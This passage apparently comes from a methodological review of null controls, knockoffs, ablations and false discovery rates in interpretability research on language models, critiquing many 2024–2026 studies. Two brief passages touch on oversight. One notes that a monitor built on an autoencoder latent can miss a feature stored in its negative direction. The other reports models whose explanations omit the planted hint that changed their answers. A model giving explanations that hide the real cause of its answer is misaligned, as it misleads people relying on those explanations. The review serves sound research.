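The paper's figures suggest that it missed some informative latents. W was positive for 332 latents, including the 129 findings, so 203 unselected latents had a positive W, all below 0.158. The other 180 latents had a W of zero or below, and 169 of those were above −0.158. If all the latents between −0.158 and 0.158 were null, coin flips would produce a positive majority as large as 203 to 169 only about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that a few dozen informative latents fell short of the threshold, provided that the knockoffs were good enough for the coin-flip rule to hold.

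A latent can also fail because another latent carries the same information. If two latents were identical, neither would add any information beyond the other, and both would count as null even if they tracked sentiment perfectly.

As evidence that the findings are real, Enkhbayar reports that the average W of the selected latents (0.363) was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest (0.067). But he had selected them for their high W, so a gap was inevitable. If all 512 values were noise from a normal distribution, the top 129 would still show a ratio of about 2. The rest of the gap reflects the long positive tail of W, which the filter had already used to select the latents, so the ratio isn't independent evidence. The paper also reports a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 1.79 between the two groups and calls it large, but normally distributed noise would give about 2.7.

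Enkhbayar also describes the five latents with the most negative W, from −0.297 to −0.445, as misleading features whose knockoffs carried more useful signal. A knockoff can't carry more signal than its latent, because the researcher generates it from the latents without using the labels. About half of all null latents should have negative W by chance. The paper reports only one random draw of knockoffs, and a new draw would probably give different latents the most negative values.

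Even a flawless filter would have shown only that these latents are associated with the dataset's labels. The analysis didn't involve Pythia's output, so it can't show that the model uses the information, as Enkhbayar recognises.

### Testing known circuits against random ones

An earlier attempt at formal error control concerned circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits from previous research. Two were synthetic, in networks that researchers had compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models. Shi and colleagues began with three strict tests:

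- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often, with each ahead on 40–60% of examples.
- **Independence:** after the researchers disable the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing most connections from random paths that the researchers add to it.

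The added connections in the minimality test are null components, because the researchers assume that the circuit doesn't need them.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction (completing a repeated sequence) | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring (next variable name in Python documentation) | Failed | Failed | Passed |
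| Indirect object (who received something) | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than (a later year than the one given) | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A circuit passes these tests when researchers find no significant evidence against it, so a test with little power is easy to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure. The Bonferroni correction in the minimality test also makes passing easier, because it requires stronger evidence to call any one connection unnecessary. The docstring circuit passed, yet Shi and colleagues could still remove a few of its connections without harm. The tests therefore limit the risk of rejecting a good circuit but don't control the false discovery rate, which concerns bad circuits that are accepted.

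Two further tests do address that risk. For these, Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits by following random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit had enough connections. They then tested whether the known circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits would, which at the 5% level required beating at least 96 of the 100. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. The docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits containing 30% of them.

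A known circuit passed the other test if disabling it did more damage than disabling a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, and all but the docstring circuit passed when they came from the whole model. But for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, disabling the known circuit did more damage than disabling the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that this measure is not enough to judge a circuit. The odd result disappeared when they disabled connections by setting them to zero instead of copying in activations from an altered prompt.

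The random circuits were also easier to beat than a full null pipeline would have been, because each was a single draw, while the known circuits were found by a search. The best of 1,000 random circuits would almost always beat 96 of 100 new ones. To account for the search, researchers need to run it on a null as well. And since Shi and colleagues tested each circuit separately, their results don't give a false discovery rate for circuits in general.

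Later work has matched the random circuits more closely to the circuits being tested. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) includes circuits made of SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B. For these, it draws its control from latents that receive a score for their effect on the output on at least one training example. The model has 425,984 latents across its 26 layers, but only about 10,700 to 31,100 receive a score on any one example, so a random draw from the full set would consist mostly of latents that do nothing on that example.

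### Checking results as they come in

Researchers often stop testing when their results look convincing, or switch to the prompts where they expect trouble. An ordinary test's false positive rate rises from 5% to about 19% if someone checks it at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result. Nulls are a poor remedy for either practice, because researchers would have to repeat the same judgement calls for every null.

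*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the usual confidence interval with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all simultaneously contain the true value with probability of at least, say, 95%. This guarantee holds however often researchers check the results and whenever they stop sampling.

The simplest version allows this freedom but gives wider intervals. With 2,000 interventions and scores between 0 and 1, the standard interval for a fixed sample size is ±0.030, while the sequence gives ±0.070. Asiaee also uses a narrower version based on betting. For each possible average score, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next result will be higher or lower than that value. If the value is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units.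 The interval excludes any value at which the gambler reaches 20 units. With scores that vary little, this version narrowed the interval to about ±0.005.

Asiaee applied both versions to circuits of three to 13 attention heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. The score measures how much of the model's normal behaviour returns when the researchers copy a circuit's activations from a normal prompt into an altered one. The circuits' average scores were between 0.959 and 0.972. The betting version needed 102 tests to certify that the 13-head circuit's average was at least 0.90, while the simple version needed 1,875.

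The framework also lets researchers oversample cases where they suspect failures. They give these cases less weight, so that the average still describes the original mix of interventions. This helps them find failures, but it can slow certification. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, certifying one simplified model took 131 tests with this sampling, compared with 64 without it.

Asiaee's method makes a score reliable, but it can't show that only a good explanation would get that score. For example, one null in the digit experiments kept a random half of a layer's 512 neurons as a supposed simplification of the network. When Asiaee swapped about 10% of them between images, the simplified network agreed with the original about 95% of the time, and 249 tests certified a fidelity of at least 90%. With half of the neurons swapped, agreement fell to 52%, and neither this null nor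 any of the competing simplifications was certified.

A confidence sequence covers one claim chosen in advance. Asiaee recommends a Bonferroni correction for a search over many components and identifies controlling the false discovery rate as the next step.

### A false discovery rate based on ablations

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) controls the false discovery rate for SAE latents. Khera compares the model's behaviour with and without each latent and turns the results into an *e-value*. An e-value is a gambler's money after a series of bets that would be fair or unfavourable if the latent had no effect. e-BH, an adaptation of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, then accepts the k latents with the highest e-values, out of K, if each has an e-value of at least K/(kα), where α is the target rate. e-BH works however the e-values depend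 on each other, and researchers can stop at any sample size.

On artificial data with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, it accepted six of 89 candidates at a target false discovery rate of 5%, so each must have had an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task.

Gaussian knockoffs selected no latents on the same data. This is weak evidence against them, because at a 5% target the knockoff filter selects either no latents or at least 20. If Khera used the same target for both methods and only about six latents mattered, the filter would usually select none, however good the knockoffs were. The two methods also test different claims, since knockoffs test for association and Khera's method tests for an effect of ablation.

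### Standard corrections in current studies

Other researchers compute ordinary p-values and correct them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) searched for "reasoning features" by comparing each latent's activity on 1,000 texts that contained reasoning and 1,000 that didn't. Latents had to have a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of at most 0.01, an AUROC of at least 0.6 and a minimum effect size.

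The correction made no practical difference here. With 1,000 texts in each group, the AUROC of an unrelated latent has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so 0.6 is nearly eight standard deviations above chance. The p-value would be around 10⁻¹⁴, low enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million latents. Any latent that passes is therefore unlikely to have done so by chance. A more serious risk is that the two sets of texts differ in something other than reasoning, such as vocabulary, which no correction for multiple tests can detect.

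*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to 153 tests. The study examined whether attention patterns in two models trained on gene activity in millions of cells reveal which genes regulate which others.

The procedure assumes that each p-value is valid, meaning that a test with no real effect gives a p-value below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, and likewise for every other threshold. It also assumes that the p-values are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways. Many of Kendiukhov's tests reuse the same cells and the same baseline, so they aren't independent. Candès and colleagues note that correlation usually leaves the false discovery rate below its target, but can make the share of false discoveries vary widely from one list to another.

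When very different tests are pooled, the easy findings also loosen the threshold for doubtful ones. If 100 of 153 tests had overwhelmingly small p-values, the next one could pass at a 5% target with a p-value as high as 0.033 (0.05 × 101/153). False discoveries could then make up far more than 5% of the findings that readers care about most.

Kendiukhov's most informative results came from baselines and random controls. Attention scores predicted which genes would respond when researchers suppressed another gene, with an AUROC of about 0.70, but the variance of each gene's activity alone reached 0.88. Kendiukhov also ranked one model's 324 attention heads by how well they matched known gene regulation. Disabling the top 50 had no significant effect on the model's predictions (p = 0.10), while disabling 20 random heads lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.704 to 0.697 (p < 10⁻⁸).

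## Does a finding that beats every null describe a real mechanism?

Like Kendiukhov's attention heads, an SAE latent can look meaningful without having the expected effect on the model's output. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the enrichment test rejected every null, but a later ablation experiment supported fewer than half of the accepted latents it could test.

### How much do 16 rejections prove?

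The study trained one autoencoder on each of four layers, two in Pythia-160M and two in Pythia-410M. Its enrichment test divides how often a token comes next when a latent fires by how often it comes next overall, and accepts ratios above four. The random direction, the scrambled latent, the noisy copy and the latent that almost never fired all failed this test on all four layers.

Even if the 16 nulls were independent draws, the true null acceptance rate could be about 17%, since at that rate all 16 would be rejected with probability (1 − 0.17)¹⁶, or about 5%. (The 21% given earlier is the upper end of a two-sided interval.) Across the four settings, 4,490 of the 11,068 latents that survived the early filters passed the enrichment threshold. If 17% of empty latents pass, up to 42% of those findings could be false.

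The nulls were also very easy to reject. The threshold was 4, and none scored above 1.2. Even the noisy copies scored only 1.0 to 1.2, although the latents they were copied from scored between 137 and 187. According to the study's appendix, "this suite tests little".

A short calculation suggests why the scores were so low. By Bayes' rule,

enrichment = P(token | fires)/P(token) = P(fires | token)/P(fires) ≤ 1/P(fires)

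so a unit that fires on half of all tokens can't score above two, whatever it represents. The random, scrambled and noisy nulls were simple projections of the activations onto a direction, with negative values set to zero. They didn't have to compete for one of the 32 places that the autoencoder allows on each token, so they may well have fired very often. A learned latent in the smaller model fires on about 0.5% of tokens on average (32 out of 6,144), which allows a score of up to 192. If the nulls failed because they fired too often, their failure reveals little about how often the test accepts an empty latent that fires rarely.

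In the first run, which labelled a latent with the token it fired on instead of the next token, one noisy copy scored 69 and passed.

### Ablating the latents that passed

The study then took the 150 most enriched latents from each setting and tested them on fresh text. It subtracted each latent's contribution from the activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. If the latent's label is "Paris", removing it should harm predictions where the next token is "Paris" more than predictions elsewhere. The test statistic was

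S = (ΔL_label − ΔL_other)/SE

where ΔL_label and ΔL_other are the increases in prediction error at the two kinds of position, and SE is the standard error of their difference. Ablation supported a latent if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_label was positive.

Removing any active latent may do some damage, so each tested latent had three matched controls. These came from the same layer and fired about as often and as strongly, but had different labels. The study also ablated the controls and measured the effect on the tested latent's label.

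Ablation supported 45% of 405 latents, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 29 to 58 percentage points. The 0.5% is a little low because it required a majority of a latent's three controls to pass. With one control per latent, the figure is 2%, about what chance would produce. Even at that rate, chance would account for only about eight of the 183 supported latents. Enrichment therefore helps find latents with specific effects, although ablation did not support most of the latents it found here.

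The 405 latents exclude 191 whose labels were too rare in the fresh text to test, and four that had no suitable control. Among the 191, 118 shared one label, the "send" in "Townsend", a name that appeared in only one article in the text used for labelling. If all 191 count as unsupported, the supported share falls from 45% to 31%.

The researchers had committed in advance to withdrawing their claim if the interval for the difference included zero. The first run supported 46% of latents and 7% of controls. After seeing that result, they changed several parts of the analysis, including how they defined a label and matched controls. This weakens the commitment, but the gap was large both before and after the changes.

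### Could the ablation test have missed real effects?

The other 55% of the latents would be false discoveries only if the claim were that each latent has this particular effect, and if the test detected every latent that does.

The study used positive controls to find out how sensitive the test was. For each label, it calculated the direction in activation space that raises the label's score fastest (the gradient) and ablated that direction. This should harm predictions of that label more than other predictions.

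| Setting | Latents supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% | 55% | 19% |

In the two Pythia-160M settings, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the latents. If it were equally sensitive to the latents' effects, about 45% of the latents would have the effect (0.40 ÷ 0.90), so missed effects would account for few of the unsupported latents. But the gradient is an unusually powerful direction, and an ordinary latent's effect may be much harder to detect. If the test detected only half of the real effects, 80% of the latents would have the effect.

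The positive controls failed in Pythia-410M. At layer 8, ablating the gradient direction nearly always harmed predictions of the label less than it harmed other predictions. This may be because ablation removes whatever amount of a direction is present, and if the activations point away from the gradient, removing it helps the label. The test's sensitivity in this model is therefore unknown, but the test may still be useful there, since it supported 42% of latents and only 2% of matched controls at the same layer.

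The study also tested the opposite intervention, activating each latent where it was normally silent and checking whether this helped the model predict the label. Activation supported 65% of the 405 latents, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. At least one of the two interventions supported 70%. The 65% is harder to interpret than the 45% from ablation, because the activation test was not planned in advance and had no matched controls. Without those controls, it is unknown how many equally active latents with other labels would have passed.

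### Why a latent can fail an ablation test without being inert

Ablation tests whether the model currently depends on a latent, while activation tests whether the latent's direction can influence the output. A latent can pass the activation test and fail the ablation test if another pathway has the same effect, as in the GPT-2 experiment where the model still chose the right name after researchers removed 15 name latents. It can also fail the ablation test because its label is wrong. A latent labelled "Paris" might affect predictions about cities in general, or about something unrelated that often appears near the word.

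A latent can also fail an ablation test because it is already at zero. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this in a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions. Such a network sometimes stores two features in opposite directions along one line. The autoencoder learned a single latent for the line. Its activity can't be negative, so it fired for one feature and never for the other. Ablating it had exactly zero effect on the second feature, but forcing it to a negative value produced that feature. In five such pairs, the effect on the intended feature was 143 to 310 times the average effect on the others.

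Even in a well-trained autoencoder, two of the 22 features that the toy network represented well were in this position, each with a cosine similarity above 0.999 to its latent. A researcher would conclude from ablation that the latent is irrelevant to the second feature, but from steering that it is an excellent match. Both results are correct, but a monitor based on the latent would never detect the second feature. It is unclear how common this is in language models. When Bal tested 83 concepts on a GPT-2 autoencoder, only seven had a close match, and one of those seven latents did not fire for its concept.

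### Why observation can't settle what an intervention does

Enrichment is an observational score, since researchers calculate it from activations that occur naturally. Guo and colleagues give a simple example of how much such a score can differ from the effect of an intervention. In it, two units always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first unit predicts the output perfectly, and would beat any number of random directions or shuffled labels. But changing the first unit while holding the second fixed does not change the output.

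Their general proof extends this idea. Let F(x) be the network's output for activations x, and let x₁ be the activations on one observed prompt. Choose a vector ζ that is perpendicular to every difference between observed activations, and define a second network by

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

The extra term is zero on every observed prompt, so the two networks produce identical data. Any score based on those data, such as a correlation, an enrichment or a probe's accuracy, is also the same for both. But the effect of adding a steering vector u to the activations differs in the second network from its effect in the first by ζ · u. If u has any component outside the directions in which the prompts vary, researchers can choose ζ to give this difference any value, so the observations are compatible with a steering effect of any size and either sign.

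The proof allows any network that differs from the real one by a linear term, so stronger assumptions about how networks behave could narrow the range. More varied prompts also help, because they leave fewer directions unexplored, but researchers often have few prompts of the same kind. Guo and colleagues compared at most 11 prompts at a time, which can vary in no more than ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside those directions.

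Researchers with access to the weights can calculate the gradient, which also covers the unexplored directions. This is why gradients predicted the direction of an ablation's effect so much better than probes did.

| Model | Gradient had the right sign | Probe had the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

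The probes did worse than a coin flip partly because they read only the last token. They predicted zero effect for latents that fired only on earlier tokens, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Gradients are also limited, because they describe small changes. When the researchers steered with five times a latent's maximum natural activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most latents. Even a correct prediction of an ablation's effect doesn't show that the latent is necessary for the behaviour, or that it is the only mechanism behind it.

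### Several explanations can beat the same null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two errors besides estimation error (such as an uncorrected search) and a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, both discussed earlier. *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the kind under consideration fits the network badly. *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

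Nulls help with estimation error and with many mismatches. They help much less with non-identifiability, because beating a null shows only that a finding is better than an empty one, not that it is better than other good explanations.

The paper's worked example has just two internal units, A and B. Both copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, researchers set every unit outside it to zero and check whether the output stays the same. The table shows what each possible circuit predicts.

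| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs (the first two columns), all three non-empty circuits are perfect and the empty one fails. Choosing the smallest circuit can't decide between A alone and B alone, because they are the same size. Any rule that treats the two units alike must rank these two circuits equally.

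An estimated false discovery rate would not reveal the problem. If a larger network contained many pairs like this, a pipeline could report one unit from each pair, reject every null and estimate a rate of zero. Each reported unit would be enough to produce the behaviour, but it would be false to claim that the network relies on that unit alone.

Something similar happens in real language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions. In one, the model must first identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* to reach the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In this example, the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Across three small models,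 the replacement switched the preferred answer to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

The 12 neurons had passed by the usual standard. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer alone. A researcher who found either subset first could have reported it as the mechanism, citing the same random control as support.

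### When an intervention gives the wrong impression

Interventions are better evidence of causation than correlations, but the effect still has to match the claim. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a model for the capitals of countries and set 12 selected neurons to zero. The correct answer's lead over the alternative fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries had no effect. The neurons had almost the same values on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relied on, rather than information about the capital. The random-neuron control couldn't detect this because random neurons don't supply such an important constant.

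The ablation test in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* partly guards against this mistake by comparing the damage to a label with the damage elsewhere. A latent whose ablation causes general damage would pass only if that damage fell mainly on the label.

A more elaborate intervention can even create a connection that the network doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. It then adds a hypothetical neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, with no outgoing connections, so the neuron can't affect anything. Suppose a researcher studies the direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb, and copies the value along it from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The two sentences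 differ by 2 on the gender neuron and by 0 on the verb direction, but the copying changes both by 1. If that is enough to change the verb, the model will switch from "is" to "are", as though it used gender to choose the verb.

A random direction would be very unlikely to do this, so the finding would easily beat a random null. Sutter and colleagues found features of this kind in trained models too, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They used linear maps, which had looked much safer than non-linear ones in the earlier experiments on random networks.

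### The realist reply

A realist about mechanisms can accept all of this and still hold that each network implements a particular algorithm. On this view, several explanations survive because the tests were too weak, and the remedy is better tests. The example with units A and B supports the realist. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the real network's output, but the circuit with B alone predicts no change. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both units survives, which is correct because the network has two pathways.

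*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a realist needs evidence that singles out one algorithm, though it doesn't reject realism. It also proves that, when some explanation fits perfectly, adding interventions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. But it is hard to know which interventions to add. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts, which researchers may not know. Strict tests can also leave many candidates. Méloux and colleagues tested two different algorithms on the small XOR network with 85 perfect circuits by swapping activations between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches between the algorithms and the network's neurons, including some for each algorithm.

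He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out when a finite set of experiments can settle such a question. They define a distance D* between the actual mechanism and the nearest one that would make the claim false, measured by how much information each intervention provides for telling the two apart. If D* is zero, no number of interventions can establish the claim. If it is positive, the average number needed to establish the claim with an error probability of at most α is at least

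log(1/α)/D*

At an error rate of 5%, the numerator is about 3. A claim with a D* of 0.01 would therefore need at least 300 interventions on average.

They applied this to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims, mostly about circuits. They also showed that networks with the same behaviour can have different mechanisms. In 30 small networks that all solved the same task perfectly, the smallest group of units that carried the answer at least 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

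These results support a modest realism, the view that some statements about a network's internal workings are true and that experiments can establish them. But the certified claims were narrower than a full account of an algorithm. A typical claim was that some group of at most two or three attention heads was enough to carry the answer, though another group might also be enough.

Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if the aim is only to predict or control a model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. However, two circuits that both reproduce a model's normal behaviour may not make the same predictions about what happens when the model is altered. In the example with A and B, disabling only A would not suppress the output.

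## Which units should serve as nulls, and how would a study use them?

No null is ideal. A unit that never fires or has no connection to the output certainly lacks the claimed effect, but almost any test will screen it out. A learned latent that fires as often as the candidates is a better stand-in for them, but it may have some of the effect.

### Eight kinds of null

The last column of the table applies the equal-chance assumption by comparing each null with an empty latent.

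| Null | Preserves | Destroys | False explanation it tests | As likely to pass as an empty latent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Length | Any link to the network's activations | Any change of this size has the effect | No, usually too easy to reject |
| Covariance-matched direction | Length and the typical spread of activations | Learned structure | Any direction in which activations vary has the effect | Closer, but often still too easy |
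| Scrambled latent | The latent's individual weights | Their arrangement | The sizes of the weights are enough | No, it is much like a random direction |
| Near-dead latent | A place in the trained dictionary | Nearly all activity | The pipeline labels units on too little data | No, filters usually remove it |
| Active latent tied to another concept | Firing rate, strength and a learned direction | The link to the tested concept, by assumption | Any active latent has the effect | Roughly, unless it carries the effect |
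| Shuffled labels | Activations and the whole search | The link between activations and labels | The search finds something under any labelling | Often, for claims of association |
| Reinitialised block | Embeddings and the other layers' weights | What the block learned | The finding doesn't depend on the block's training | Unclear, because the activations change |
| Planted unit with no path to the output | Any activity the researchers give it | All influence on the output | Correlation alone is enough to pass | Never in ablation tests, often in correlational ones |

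Each null tests a different explanation, so one can't replace another. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the same point about unaltered edits, edits of matched size and measurements of side effects.

Near-dead latents can also be too hard to reject. If "Paris" makes up 0.1% of next tokens, a latent that fired only once, just before "Paris", has an enrichment of 1,000. A pipeline without a minimum number of activations would accept it.

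Planted units are the only ones in the table that are certain to be causal nulls. Ablating one changes nothing, so a working ablation test will never report an effect, and counting it among the nulls only lowers the estimated false discovery rate. Planted units are more useful for testing pipelines that infer a causal role from correlations. For example, researchers can give a planted unit the recorded activity of a latent that tracks sentiment. If the pipeline reports that this unit drives the model's judgement of a review, the report is certainly wrong.

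Active latents have the opposite problem. Suppose that 2% of them have the tested effect and that the pipeline detects half of those. This adds one percentage point to the null acceptance rate and, with 400 findings among 10,000 candidates, 25 points to the estimated false discovery rate. Researchers could exclude latents that correlate with the tested concept, but if the pipeline also selects by correlation, the remaining nulls will rarely pass and the estimate will be too low. The exclusions should rely on information that the pipeline doesn't use, just as geneticists chose safe-targeting guides from existing records of gene regulation.

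No type of null is both certain to be null and realistic, so a study should use several types and report their results separately. Pooling them would hide differences between types. For example, if none of 375 random directions and 15 of 375 matched latents pass, the pooled rate is 2%, but the separate rates are 0% and 4%.

### How the choice of null changes the verdict

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also tested a way of matching up the activations of two networks. Researchers fit a map from one network's activations to the other's and accept it if it predicts new activations well or if a standard similarity score called CKA is high. In four comparisons between language models, this test rejected every null in which the second network was untrained. But when the study rotated the map at random, which destroys the match, the test still accepted it in three of the four. CKA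 compares the two sets of activations without using the map, so changing the map can't lower it. With only untrained networks as nulls, the study would have found no false positives.

In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with single latents. They trained three language models on artificial medical notes and looked for latents they could suppress to stop the models from repeating private details. For each of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of detail, they chose the latent that worked best on a separate set of examples. At layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the latent chosen for names lowered the log-probability of the private text by 4.57, compared with 1.97 for random directions of the same size.

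Lee and colleagues then replaced the random directions with those of 20 other latents from the same autoencoder. Fourteen of them had a larger effect than the chosen latent, which gives a Monte Carlo p-value of 15/21, or 0.71. These larger effects probably occur because a push of this size along most learned directions disrupts the model at that layer, as 14 arbitrary latents are unlikely to all represent names.

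The test could also detect a specific effect. At layer 16, none of the 20 other latents matched the chosen one, and random directions had almost no effect. Suppressing the chosen latent changed the model's scores on three knowledge tests by at most one point, while suppressing two of the less specific latents lowered them by 12 to 34 points.

### Matching the right properties

A control may need to match the size of a change to the input. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) examined models of EEG recordings. Some latents in these models seemed especially sensitive to the removal of alpha waves, a common brain rhythm. Much of this extra sensitivity disappeared when the control changes distorted the recording as much as removing alpha waves did.

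Closely matched controls may not exist. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studied latents that respond to a single token. For each latent, it looked for controls whose cosine similarity to the token's embedding was within 0.02 of the latent's own. When fewer than five controls qualified, it used the five nearest. The median difference for these nearest controls was 0.18 in one family of autoencoders and 0.51 in another. A study should therefore report how closely its controls matched, as well as its matching rule.

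### Example: shuffled labels and covariance-matched directions

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran two of these nulls side by side. The study tested whether language models draw on the cause of their answers when they explain them. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

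For each pair of options, Eftekharizadeh estimated the direction that separates hints naming one option from hints naming the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions explained about 95% of the variance between hints on new questions. Eftekharizadeh then erased the relevant direction from the activations and measured how the start of the explanation changed. The effect was small but clearly above zero, at 0.0028 on a scale where 1 is the effect of switching the hint itself.

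The first null was a random direction with the same covariance as the activations. The second was fitted in the same way as the real direction, but with the options randomly relabelled for each question. The real direction had a significantly larger effect than the covariance-matched one in all three runs, but the relabelled direction reproduced 61–76% of the real direction's effect. The study had required in advance that the 95% interval for the null's share of the effect lie below 50%.

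How researchers compare a finding with a null can matter as much as which null they choose. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the covariance-matched null alone would not have rejected the finding, which is true if the standard is a significant difference from the null. But only one of this model's 12 comparisons met the 50% limit, so the real direction must also have failed against the covariance-matched null in at least two of the three runs.

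The study also measured how much each intervention changed the activations. Erasing a direction removes whatever amount of it is present, so erasing directions of equal length can produce very different changes. In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical change for the relabelled null was 0.83 to 1.04 times that for the real direction, so the size of the change doesn't explain the null's large effect. In a fourth model, the real direction passed a test that replaced activity instead of erasing it. But it changed the activations about three times as much as the relabelled null did, and about 12 times as much as the covariance-matched null, so it may have passed only because it produced a larger change.

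The relabelled null may be too strict a comparison because it still comes from real differences between hints. It may therefore contain some of the hint's signal, much as the sign-randomised steering vectors resembled the vector under test. If so, the 61–76% overstates how much of the effect is unrelated to the hint.

### Example: activity-matched latents in a physics network

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks that solve physics equations, such as the heat equation. Each network takes a position and a time and returns a value. The researchers trained autoencoders with 512 latents on the networks' activations. For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, they selected the latent that correlated with it most strongly.

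For their first null, the researchers shuffled a quantity's values among the points 500 times and recorded the best correlation among all 512 latents each time. This matches the breadth of their own search, but the null is still far too easy to beat because shuffling destroys the smoothness of the quantity, just as it destroys slow drift in a neural recording. With 4,000 points, the best shuffled correlation would typically be only about 0.05, which two unrelated smooth patterns could easily exceed. Every equation passed by more than ten standard deviations. Sliding the pattern across the grid, or using one from another equation, would give a fairer null.

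The second null consisted of the ten latents closest to the selected one in average activity. Patil and colleagues ablated each latent and measured what fraction of the positions and times contained 80% of the effect. A smaller fraction means a more localised effect. They defined the selected latent's advantage as its fraction minus the average for the controls, so a negative number means its effect was more localised than the controls' average.

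| Equation | Selected latent minus controls |
|---|---|
| Heat | −0.025 |
| Burgers | +0.005 |
| Allen–Cahn | +0.043 |
| Convection, easy | +0.049 |
| Convection, hard | +0.125 |
| Schrödinger | −0.013 |

The average is +0.032, so by this definition the controls were slightly more localised than the selected latents. The abstract reports the opposite for structured concepts, and the results section treats positive values as favourable. Unless the signs in the table are reversed, the control results contradict the abstract's claim.

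The matching rule excluded only top-ranked latents, so a control could respond to the same quantity almost as strongly as the selected latent.

However, a better control could not have fixed this test. The network's output is a linear function of the activations at the layer under study, so ablating a latent changes the output at each point by the latent's activity there times a constant. The effect is therefore spread across points in the same way as the latent's firing. A latent with the same firing pattern and almost any other direction would get the same score, so the score is not evidence that the learned direction matters.

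### Putting nulls through every selection step

A null comparison can fail when researchers test far more neurons than nulls. Suppose they scan 400,000 neurons for ones that promote a particular word, and test 500 random directions as nulls. If an empty unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, the scan will produce about 40 false hits. The chance that none of the 500 directions will pass is 95%, so the 40 hits will look like a discovery.

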